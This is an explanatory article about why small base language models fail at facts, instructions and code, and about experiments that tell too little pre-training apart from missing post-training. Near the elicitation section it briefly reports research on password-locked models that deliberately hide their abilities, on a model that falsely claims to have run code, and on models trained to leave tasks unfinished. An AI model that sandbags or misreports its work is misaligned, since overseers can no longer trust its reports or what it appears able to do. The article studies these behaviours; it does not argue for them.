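# Weak facts, instruction following and code in small base language models: too little pre-training or no alignment training?

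## What a base model is and why its weak scores are ambiguous

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a name such as "303M" gives their count in millions. *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 68 models, defines small models as those with between 100 million and 5 billion parameters.

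A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Small base models tend to get facts wrong, ignore instructions and fail to write working code. Their developers usually blame too little pre-training, the lack of later training in how to respond, or both, but they seldom run a test that could distinguish the two causes. Such a test is necessary because of what each stage of training optimises.

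### The two stages of training

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the loss at "Paris" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training adjusts all the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over billions of positions. The loss doesn't measure truth or usefulness, and false sentences in the data count as much as true ones. The model learns facts and programming syntax to the extent that they help it predict its training data.

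Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model responds. Developers often call it alignment training, using "alignment" more narrowly than people do when they mean making AI safe in general. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same next-token loss as before but trains the model on example prompts with good responses. Often only the response tokens count towards the loss. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an influential recipe that adds reinforcement learning. Human labellers wrote demonstrations for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, and then ranked several of its outputs for the same prompt. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed GPT-3 towards outputs that the second model scored highly, which changed the training target from likely text to text that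 people prefer.

The whole procedure took less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, so OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone rarely brought out. It is much less clear whether this also holds for a model a thousandth of the size.

A base model continues the text it is given rather than treating a question as a request. After the prompt "What is the capital of France?" one plausible continuation is "The capital of France is Paris." Another is "What is the capital of Spain? What is the capital of Italy?", because questions also appear on quiz sheets, followed by more questions. Neither continuation is a mistake by the standard of pre-training. In a real example that OpenAI published, the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and GPT-3 continued with similar requests about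 gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, started to explain the moon landing.

A grader is right to mark the list of questions as wrong, but the score would be the same whether or not the model stores the fact. The same parameters might well produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is". If they don't, training the model in how to answer wouldn't help.

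### The pre-training budget and the 20-to-1 rule

The pre-training budget is the number of tokens a model processes in pre-training, including repeats, so ten passes over a billion tokens make a budget of ten billion. Developers often divide this budget by the number of parameters and compare the result with 20, a ratio that comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens that the same computation allows. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as computation increases.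 They estimated the best budget to be 8.0 billion tokens for 400 million parameters and 20.2 billion tokens for a billion parameters.

To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computation as the older Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

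The rule is about spending, and it is easy to misread as a measure of when a model has had enough. One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs makes the difference plain:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by having only D training tokens. If N is fixed, the third term keeps shrinking as D grows, even past D = 20N. Beyond that point, however, a larger model trained with the same compute would have reached a lower loss. "Compute-optimal" therefore describes an efficient use of compute, and a small model that meets the rule may still have a lot left to learn.

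The ratio is fairly robust within the original data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) repeated the fit using three interpretations of the models' sizes, which differed by up to 15.2%, and got about 20 each time. But the ratio changes with the training recipe. Wang (2026) reports an optimum of about 10.5 for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open code for training small models. About 55% of nanochat's parameters are in lookup tables that require no arithmetic, so the ratio must also depend on whether one counts them.

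Companies that build small models for practical use train them on far more tokens than the rule prescribes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers accept higher training costs because smaller models are cheaper to run. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M-Base* lists a training budget of 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter, which is 4,000 times what the rule prescribes. Its *LFM2.5-230M* lists 19 trillion, or about 83,000 per parameter. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Summer-0.5B-S1*. That source documents a model trained on about 16 billion tokens, and its developer presents the model's weak scores as the result of that small budget. However, Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between training budget and accuracy across small models, especially above a trillion tokens, where data quality often mattered more.

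### Three weaknesses and the causes that developers name

TinyBrainBot-303M is a hobbyist's base model, trained on a home server with two graphics cards. It saw 4.7 billion tokens, about 15.5 per parameter, which is somewhat short even of the 2022 rule. Its developer, nkthebass, describes its factual knowledge as shallow and fragile in *TinyBrainBot-303m-base*, the model card (the documentation page that comes with a released model). Writing "france" instead of "France" can change an answer, and the MMLU score is roughly what guessing would give. The developer attributes this to the deliberately small number of training tokens, because "capability scales with tokens", but explains the failure to follow instructions differently, saying that the base model only completes text and that anyone who wants to chat should use the Instruct version.

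Both explanations are reasonable, but the developer's later model cards show how weakly they are supported. The Instruct version, which went through SFT on about 33,000 prompts and responses, answers questions and follows simple instructions. Yet nkthebass, in *TinyBrainBot-303m-instruct*, still calls its facts fragile, with the same sensitivity to phrasing and capital letters. The card reports about 23% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. That fits the idea that post-training does not supply missing facts, although a sample of 200 questions is too small to reveal a modest gain. For the next base model, also with 303 million parameters, nkthebass changed the diagnosis and, in *tinybrainbot-303mV2-base*, attributed near-random scores on MMLU and two other tests to "the size ceiling of a 303M".

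Size alone cannot explain the weak scores. The next model in the series had 326 million parameters and was trained on about 10 billion tokens. In *tinybrainbot-320mV2-base*, nkthebass compares its results with those of SmolLM-360M, which is only a tenth larger but was trained on about 600 billion tokens. SmolLM scores 70 against 50 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 34 against 27.4 on MMLU. SmolLM's developers also filtered their data aggressively, so the comparison leaves open whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference.

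Code ability was also missing in another small model, a nanochat run with 286 million parameters. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026) gives its planned budget as 5.7 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. *Quality Assessment of 286M Base Model* (2026), a short verdict written by an AI system, reports that at the end of that budget the model continued the prompt "def fibonacci(n):", which opens a Python function, with a made-up dictionary definition. It continued "import torch", an ordinary first line in a Python program, with a dictionary or encyclopaedia entry. The assessment calls the lack of code understanding "expected at this scale without SFT".

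That phrase combines two causes, size and missing post-training, and neither is tested. A test would need a fine-tuned copy, a larger model trained on the same data, or at least a count of the code in the training text. The explanation is also not obviously right, because both prompts are already the beginnings of Python files. A model can continue them in Python without instruction tuning, but it needs to have seen enough Python in its training data.

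An earlier AI-written verdict on the same run is no better supported. *Training Run Undertrained per Scaling Laws* attributes a wrong answer about the capital of France to the training budget, then only 0.66 billion tokens. (It puts the ratio at 5.95 tokens per parameter, but its own figures give 2.3.) The answer was right by 5.7 billion tokens, but this is weak evidence for that explanation because it comes from one prompt and the data seem to have changed in between. The early run was named after the FineWeb-Edu dataset, while the continuation used ClimbMix.

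Professional releases can be just as hard to interpret. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* describes an improved model that was pre-trained on 28 trillion tokens, up from 10 trillion for its predecessor, and that also received large-scale reinforcement learning. Readers cannot tell from the finished model which of the two changes improved which abilities.

### Five rival explanations

When a small base model does badly on a test, at least five explanations are available, and several may be true at once.

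1. The model had too few tokens. It has room for the fact or the skill, but pre-training stopped too early, and more text of the same kind would help.

2. It has too few parameters. In this case more of the same text would bring little, because there is a limit to what a model of a given size can store or compute. Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, suspects such a limit in a Turkish model of 151 million parameters. Keeping track of who is who in a long story did not improve with any change of data over eight rounds, and neither did arithmetic with a wrong number in the conversation. Teke concedes that an untried change might still have worked and plans to repeat the tests on a larger model.

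3. The data mixture is wrong: the budget may be ample, but too little of it resembles what the test asks for. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, isolated this cause unusually well. From one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of a model with 1.9 billion parameters, they continued pre-training twice for 50,000 steps, and the only difference was that one run included 7% instruction data. MMLU came out at 51.21 instead of 43.75, and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, at 18.29 instead of 12.20. HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest ending of a passage, fell from 63.21 to 57.80. Both runs count as pre-training, so the label "base model" is no guarantee that a model has never met an instruction with its answer.

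4. There was no post-training. The ability exists, but the output takes the wrong form. This can matter a great deal for how people judge a model: OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It is no cure-all. Teke's model went through SFT on 154,506 conversations and still cannot write code. The documentation of another small chat model, *ohara-chat-d12*, describes it as having "the form of knowledge without the content".

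5. The measurement is faulty, and the score misrepresents the model. A wrong chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, can be enough. nkthebass warns that line breaks in place of spaces between turns make the Instruct model ramble without stopping. Tests can also flatter. An early version of Teke's model refused 64 out of 64 dangerous requests when the training data shared the test's wording, and 34 out of 64 when the wording was new. And chance plays a larger part than most model cards allow for. Three runs of one recipe, different only in their random seed, scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, while the last fourteen checkpoints, across every recipe Teke had tried, ranged from 75 to 82.

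## Which experiments can separate the two causes

Both explanations are claims about models that nobody has trained. If the cause is too little pre-training, the same model would have scored better after training on more text, and if it is missing post-training, the model would have scored better after SFT or something similar. To check either claim, a developer has to train the missing model or find an experiment that takes less compute and can stand in for it.

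### Four models instead of one

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, use statisticians' notation for treatment effects to define the effect of a training stage as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the model's performance with the stage and Y(0) is its performance without it. A doctor can observe only one of these outcomes for each patient, but a developer can measure both by copying a saved checkpoint and fine-tuning only one copy.

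Two suspected causes make four possible outcomes. Let S(d, a) be the score of a model with pre-training budget d, either low or high, where a = 1 if the model went through post-training and a = 0 if it did not. The effect of post-training at a given budget is S(d,1) − S(d,0), and the effect of extra tokens is S(high,a) − S(low,a). The interaction is the amount by which the effect of post-training changes when the budget rises:

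S(high,1) − S(high,0) − S(low,1) + S(low,0)

The scores in this table are invented, to show three patterns that a real experiment might find.

| Weakness | S(low,0) | S(low,1) | S(high,0) | S(high,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 8 | 10 | 31 | 34 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 12 | 38 | 15 | 62 | 21 |
| Code | 2 | 3 | 14 | 26 | 11 |

For facts, the two effects are nearly additive. More pre-training tokens add 23 or 24 points, and post-training adds 2 or 3. For instruction following, more tokens alone do almost nothing, but they raise the benefit of post-training from 26 points to 47. Code is the most misleading case, because a developer who fine-tuned only the low-budget model would gain one point and might conclude that post-training doesn't help with code, although it adds 12 points at the higher budget.

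The model cards discussed above fill at most half of such a grid. TinyBrainBot's base and Instruct versions provide the two low-budget scores, and the nanochat run provides only one score. Liquid AI's improved model and its predecessor differ in both factors, so they fill two opposite corners.

Filling all four cells takes one long pre-training run, with an early and a late checkpoint saved, and one post-training run from each. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) and *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) both fine-tune a series of checkpoints in this way. The post-training has to be the same for every checkpoint, which can be difficult. *No Second Run* describes two passes over the fine-tuning data for earlier checkpoints and one for later ones, because the earlier ones were worse at following instructions, so it ranks the two groups separately. The learning rate, which sets the size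 of each training step, can also distort the comparison. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, so an early checkpoint of a long run can score worse than a finished short run with the same number of tokens.

The interaction is also noisier than any single score, because it combines the errors of all four. On a test of 200 questions, if those errors are independent, the interaction of 11 in the invented code scores would have a standard error of about 4 points. The interaction of 1 for facts would have a standard error of between 5 and 6, making it indistinguishable from zero. Differences between training runs, like those Teke found, would add to this error. The sign of such a small interaction can also depend on whether it is measured in points or ratios. The facts interaction is slightly positive in points but negative in ratios, because post-training multiplies the score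 by 1.25 at the low budget and by only 1.10 at the high one.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate a stage's effect from records of the original run, without retraining, but it is poorly suited to this problem. The method adds up estimates for individual training steps, so its estimate for two stages together always equals the sum of their separate estimates, and it cannot detect an interaction between them. The bound on its error also grows exponentially with the number of steps after the start of the stage, and that number is largest for pre-training because it comes first.

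### Why the credit depends on the order

In the invented example, more tokens and post-training together raise the code score from 2 to 26. If we count the tokens first, they add 12 points (from 2 to 14) and post-training adds the other 12. If we count post-training first, it adds 1 point and the tokens add 23 (from 3 to 26). Both calculations are correct, so there is no single way to divide the gain between them. The two figures for tokens differ by 11 points, which is the interaction.

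Researchers had the same problem explaining progress in AI as a whole. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) divides the improvement in image classifiers among better algorithms, more computation and more data. Each factor's share depends on which one the calculation changes first, so the paper uses the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. Computation accounts for roughly 30% to 55% of the improvement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the same method to text prediction.

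For the code example, the Shapley value gives tokens (12 + 23)/2 = 17.5 points and post-training (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5 points. With two factors, each factor gets its effect on its own plus half of the interaction. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but a bad guide to what to do with a given model, because post-training adds 1 point at the low token budget and 12 at the high one. Someone deciding whether to fine-tune the low-budget model needs to know that the gain is 1 point.

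A large interaction between two factors can make it hard to tell whether there was any progress at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress in language models between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, and the rebalancing of parameters and tokens after Chinchilla. Both help more at larger scale, so progress can look unlimited or non-existent depending on which algorithm is the reference.

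### Keeping size and data mixture fixed

The grid has only two factors, so the effect of anything else that changes between its cells will look like an effect of one of them. Model size is the most common confounder. Developers who follow the 20-to-1 rule double the tokens whenever they double the parameters, so a series of their models can't show which of the two raised the score.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They combined the predictions of models of different sizes to approximate a model with, for example, large-scale pre-training and small-scale fine-tuning. Larger-scale pre-training mostly improved factual accuracy, and larger-scale fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. This fits the common view that knowledge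 comes from pre-training. But scale here meant model size, so the result doesn't show that a small model would learn more facts from more tokens.

The data mixture can matter more than model size and training budget together. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compares two Spanish-language security models with the same design and vocabulary. VectraYX-1B was larger, had more pre-training and went through a separate phase of about 6 billion tokens of training on calling software tools. VectraYX-600M had none of these advantages, but about 65% of its training text was code and technical writing. On examples from the models' own training data, the smaller model produced well-formed tool calls 6 times out of 6, and the larger one never did. The mixture is the most likely cause, since every other known difference should have favoured the larger model. Santillana still calls the pair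 "a natural experiment, not an ablation", because no one varied the mixture alone.

The data mixture can change during training even if the settings stay the same. The settings for VectraYX-600M specified 23% code and technical text and 10% instruction data, but the small sources ran out during the run of about 10 billion tokens, and the actual shares were about 65% and 0.1%. A developer who trains the same model for longer may therefore change its mixture without noticing, and then attribute the result to the extra tokens. Testing size and mixture properly as well would take 16 cells instead of 4, and credit could be assigned to the four factors in 24 different orders.

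### Four cheaper tests

A hobbyist with two graphics cards can rarely do a second, much longer pre-training run, so the usual substitutes start from the existing model.

| Test | Expected if the budget was too small | Expected if only post-training is missing | What else could produce the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt, for example by turning a question into a sentence to complete | Wrong in every form | Right in some forms | The model copies from the examples in the prompt, or has not yet learned that form of question |
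| Sample many answers | Right answers are no more common than luck would make them | Right answers turn up occasionally | There are few possible answers, the grader is lenient, or the samples are too few |
| Fine-tune lightly on general instruction data | Answers have the right form and the wrong content | The score rises after few examples | The fine-tuning data contain the tested facts or skills, or the recipe is bad |
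| Continue pre-training on the same mixture | The score keeps rising | The base model's score hardly moves | The mixture or learning rate changed, or the model is too small to improve |

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort. A common variant, the few-shot prompt, shows a few solved examples and leaves the last one for the model to complete. Sun and Dredze gave their base models four examples because models without post-training tend to do poorly with none. If a model answers a question correctly in one form but not in another, it can produce the answer but fails to retrieve it when asked the other way. Tests of factual recall rely on this contrast.

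However, a model that struggles with the form of a question may need more pre-training rather than post-training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests a model on the same facts in different forms over the course of pre-training. The model became competent at completing sentences and filling in blanks after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. Negated multiple choice took 868,000 steps, and the model could judge whether a statement was true only in a later stage of pre-training. A model between two of these points would pass one test and fail the other, and more pre-training would be enough to fix that.

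The best prompt can also change during training. *No Second Run* reports that different ways of running HumanEval, the programming test, changed rank from checkpoint to checkpoint, so it uses the highest score at each one. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it favours whichever model gets more attempts, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Every cell of the grid should therefore get the same set of prompts.

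Repeated sampling reveals abilities that a model has but rarely shows. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in k independent samples, called pass@k in tests of code, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts succeed at least once 87% of the time. Random guessing can also succeed this way. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time, so success is weak evidence of ability unless lucky answers are improbable.

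The grading method also matters. Santillana's two models scored 0.660 and 0.650 for tool use on a benchmark that searched their answers for keywords, so the larger model got credit for mentioning tools in ordinary prose.

Light fine-tuning comes closest to filling a cell of the grid, but it also has the most ways to go wrong. Whether fine-tuning counts as light depends on the amount of pre-training. The fine-tuning set in *No Second Run* contains 6.33 billion tokens, about 95% of them mathematics, science and code. That is small next to the model's 11.8 trillion pre-training tokens, but it is more than TinyBrainBot-303M was trained on in total. For a model of that kind, fine-tuning on this set would be a second pre-training run on better data.

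The choice of fine-tuning data matters even when the amount is tiny. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning can also hide what a model knows. According to *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), fine-tuning a model on questions about facts it has stored poorly makes it fail other questions it could have answered. Training on the better-stored half of the facts gave an MMLU score 7% higher than training on the other half. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned models on classification tasks, the models' scores on tasks that required written answers fell by 61.4% on average.

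Wang and Heckel's own method avoids most of the dependence on a dataset. They apply reinforcement learning with one solved example, then continue on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whatever answer the model gives most often. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, so most of it had come from familiarity with the task, although versions trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. The method suits a base model that is already good at mathematics. If a model's most common answer is usually wrong, the reward will strengthen the error. Wang and Heckel acknowledge that this kind of training can fail if the model lacks a minimum of competence.

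Continued pre-training directly tests whether the model had too little pre-training, provided that the data mixture stays the same. The Index SLM experiment showed that this condition is strict. A flat result is also hard to interpret, because the base model's score can stay flat as pre-training continues while the same checkpoints' scores after fine-tuning keep rising, as they did in *No Second Run*.

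### Success is informative and failure much less so

The first three of these tests are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability from creating one by what the model can produce within a finite budget of samples and search. The budget is necessary because a language model gives almost every possible text a nonzero probability, so in principle it can write almost anything.

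Their mathematics explains why a big gain after post-training doesn't prove that the model learned something new. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. If p₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and R(x,y) is the reward for that response, the ideal result of training is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

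Training multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose the right answer starts at 1% and a popular wrong answer at 50%. The right answer overtakes the wrong one once its reward exceeds the wrong answer's by β × ln 50, or about 3.9β. The benchmark score may then jump from near zero, even though a few hundred samples from the model before this training would probably have included the right answer.

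If elicitation succeeds, the base model already had the ability, provided the success couldn't have come from a lucky guess, an example in the prompt or a fact in the fine-tuning data. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. A model that gets a hundred samples wrong could still have a success rate of up to about 3%, and an untried prompt might work better.

Researchers can show that a model may fail at a task it is able to do by testing models whose abilities they have hidden on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, so anyone without the password would see ordinary incompetence. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to compare elicitation methods, which differed in how much of the hidden ability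 they recovered. A small base model's abilities are hidden only in the sense that the usual prompt doesn't bring them out, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

A failed round of post-training is also inconclusive. After 6 billion tokens of tool training, VectraYX-1B still gave the marker that opens a tool call a probability of only 0.001% to 0.01%. Santillana then used more varied data and a learning rate five times higher, with roughly a thousandth of the tokens. The share of well-formed calls on the training examples rose from 10% to 95.9%, and the model passed 53.6% of tests on unfamiliar prompts. The first failure was therefore due to a bad recipe, though the new one may well have taught the model the format rather than brought out an ability it already had.

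The best way to interpret a low-budget model's failure is to run a positive control, a checkpoint with a larger pre-training budget tested with exactly the same prompts, samples and fine-tuning. If that checkpoint passes, the method evidently works, and it becomes more likely that the low-budget model lacks the ability.

### Measuring how much training an ability needs

A more recent approach measures how much a model has to learn before an ability appears. If the model already has the ability, a little training should be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. So few parameters can hold little new knowledge, which suggests that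 much of the gap came from knowledge the pre-trained model had but wasn't using.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the learning in bits. For n training examples, their excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models end at 0.5 bits per answer after 1,000 examples. One has a loss of 2 bits on each of the first ten examples and 0.5 from then on, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The other averages 2 bits over the whole set, so its EDL is 1,500 bits. The two models may have the same scores before and after training, even though the second needed far more information from the examples. Memorised answers don't count towards EDL, because they don't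 reduce the loss on new examples. With random labels the EDL is about zero.

Learning the form of an answer also takes bits, mostly early in training, and can be mistaken for learning the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that carry the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons between checkpoints need the same settings. *Excess Description Length* supports its argument with simplified mathematical models, and a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports the experiments. Across tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and instruction following, elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and a single example was often enough for elicitation.

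In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a test for unwanted behaviour. They trained a random fraction of the available parameters on examples of a behaviour, then divided the score by the score after training all of them. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. Training 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model recovered 0.64 of the full effect for this behaviour, and 0.00 for two others that an extensive search had never found in the model. The difference appeared only at intermediate fractions, because the model learned none of the behaviours with too few parameters and all of them with the full set.

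The method can also miss a behaviour that a model has already learned. Kane and colleagues trained one model to leave tasks unfinished under certain conditions, and it struggled to relearn that behaviour when only 5% of its parameters could change. Their models had between 8 and 35 billion parameters and could certainly produce the behaviours being tested, but rarely did. For a base model with 300 million parameters that may never have learned to write a loop in Python, no one has yet established what fraction of the parameters to train, or how many bits it takes to teach an ability rather than bring out an existing one. A developer would have to calibrate both on a checkpoint whose abilities are already known.

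## Factual recall: facts never stored and facts not retrieved

A small base model that names the wrong capital for a country may never have stored the right one, which is an encoding failure. If the model can reproduce the fact in some other context, the error is a recall failure. These failures only partly match the two suspected causes, too little pre-training and no alignment training. More pre-training is a fairly reliable remedy for encoding failures, provided the model is large enough. Post-training is much less reliable for recall failures, because some of them originate in the pre-training text and post-training can add new ones.

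### How a fact gets into the weights

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996", about an invented person. A model that has not been trained on this name spreads its probability over many dates, so the loss at the date is high. The training step makes this date slightly more likely after this name, but later steps on other text partly undo the change. The right date usually becomes the most likely continuation only after many exposures, meaning passages that express the fact in any wording.

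Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store this way. They invented up to 10 million people, gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and turned these into short biographies. Then they trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies alone. Because the attributes are random, a model can't guess them from anything else, and the knowledge it has stored can be counted in bits. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of attributes, so describing one person takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits. If ℓ is the model's loss summed over the tokens that carry a person's attributes, then

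stored bits per person = 47.6 − ℓ / ln 2

Scores range from zero for a model that only guesses to 47.6 for one that has learned everything. Allen-Zhu and Li add the bits needed for the names, sum over all the people and divide by the number of parameters.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. A small model's size therefore limits how much it can store, and it stores less than that limit if it sees each fact too few times in training.

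At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 303 million parameters can store 606 million bits, enough for the attributes of 12.7 million invented people. Picking one capital out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, so all the world's capitals together take about 1,500. Limited capacity is therefore a poor explanation when a model of this size gets a capital wrong, but a better one when it gets an obscure fact wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold that much, but a 303-million-parameter model could hold only about a twentieth of it.

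These are best-case figures, because the biographies contained only facts to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about a trillion parameters.

### How often a model meets a fact

An exposure is different from a pass over the data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, a million times. The number of exposures is the training budget multiplied by the frequency of the fact in the text:

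| Pre-training budget | Fact found once per 10 million tokens | Once per billion tokens | Once per 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 billion (TinyBrainBot-303M) | 470 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 40 billion | 4,000 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 1 trillion | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 28 trillion (LFM2.5-350M) | 2,800,000 | 28,000 | 280 |

A budget of 40 billion tokens is what the 20-to-1 rule prescribes for a model with 2 billion parameters. Such a model meets a once-per-billion fact only 40 times, well short of the 100 exposures at which storage had already dropped by half. With a trillion tokens it would meet the same fact 1,000 times. For common facts the extra tokens hardly matter, which is why a low-budget model can do well on capitals and badly on almost everything else. (The table assumes that the data mixture stays the same as the budget grows.)

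Real training text also contains much that is useless for answering questions, so a model needs many more exposures to learn each useful fact. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven of every eight training tokens came from junk biographies. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Compared with that same junk-free run, the shortfall was a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Starting each useful passage with a special marker, similar to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A developer whose model has weak factual knowledge can therefore try cleaner or better-labelled text before paying for more of it.

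Researchers had seen the effect of exposure in real models before anyone measured it in bits. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compares accuracy on trivia questions with the number of pre-training documents relevant to each one. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Questions about famous things might be easier, so the researchers also retrained a model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy dropped most on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

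Model size also mattered. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters. The small model's errors on those questions were probably due to its size rather than a scarcity of relevant documents, perhaps because it had too few parameters to store these facts along with so much other text.

### Why a token count doesn't measure the budget for facts

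If recall depends on exposures, a developer could choose a limited set of facts and write each one out many times. The company PleIAs and its academic partners did this with SYNTH, the dataset behind *It's All Training* (2026). They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used language models to generate roughly 100 question-answer pairs per passage, varying the language, the style and the kind of user, which produced almost 80 billion tokens. Their Baguettotron models learn facts and answer formats from this text in a single stage, with no separate post-training.

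To measure factual accuracy, the researchers asked each model about 500 people, places and other Wikipedia subjects. They split the answers into individual claims and had another model check them against the relevant article. Precision is the share of supported claims among those that the article either supports or contradicts. The last column shows supported claims as a share of all claims, including those the article doesn't settle.

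| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Supported share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-350M | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 trillion | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| LFM2.5-350M | 28 trillion | 59.3% | 22.0% |
| OPT-350M | 180 billion | 17.2% | 6.6% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |

Baguettotron-350M outperformed models of about its size trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens, although its margin of error for precision overlaps with SmolLM2's. OPT-350M, an older model trained on a similar amount of ordinary text, did far worse. These results are less surprising given how often the dataset repeats its sources. The 600M model went through the dataset about twice, so it was trained on each source passage roughly 200 times in different wordings. In the same amount of web text, only facts that occur more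 than once per billion tokens would appear that often.

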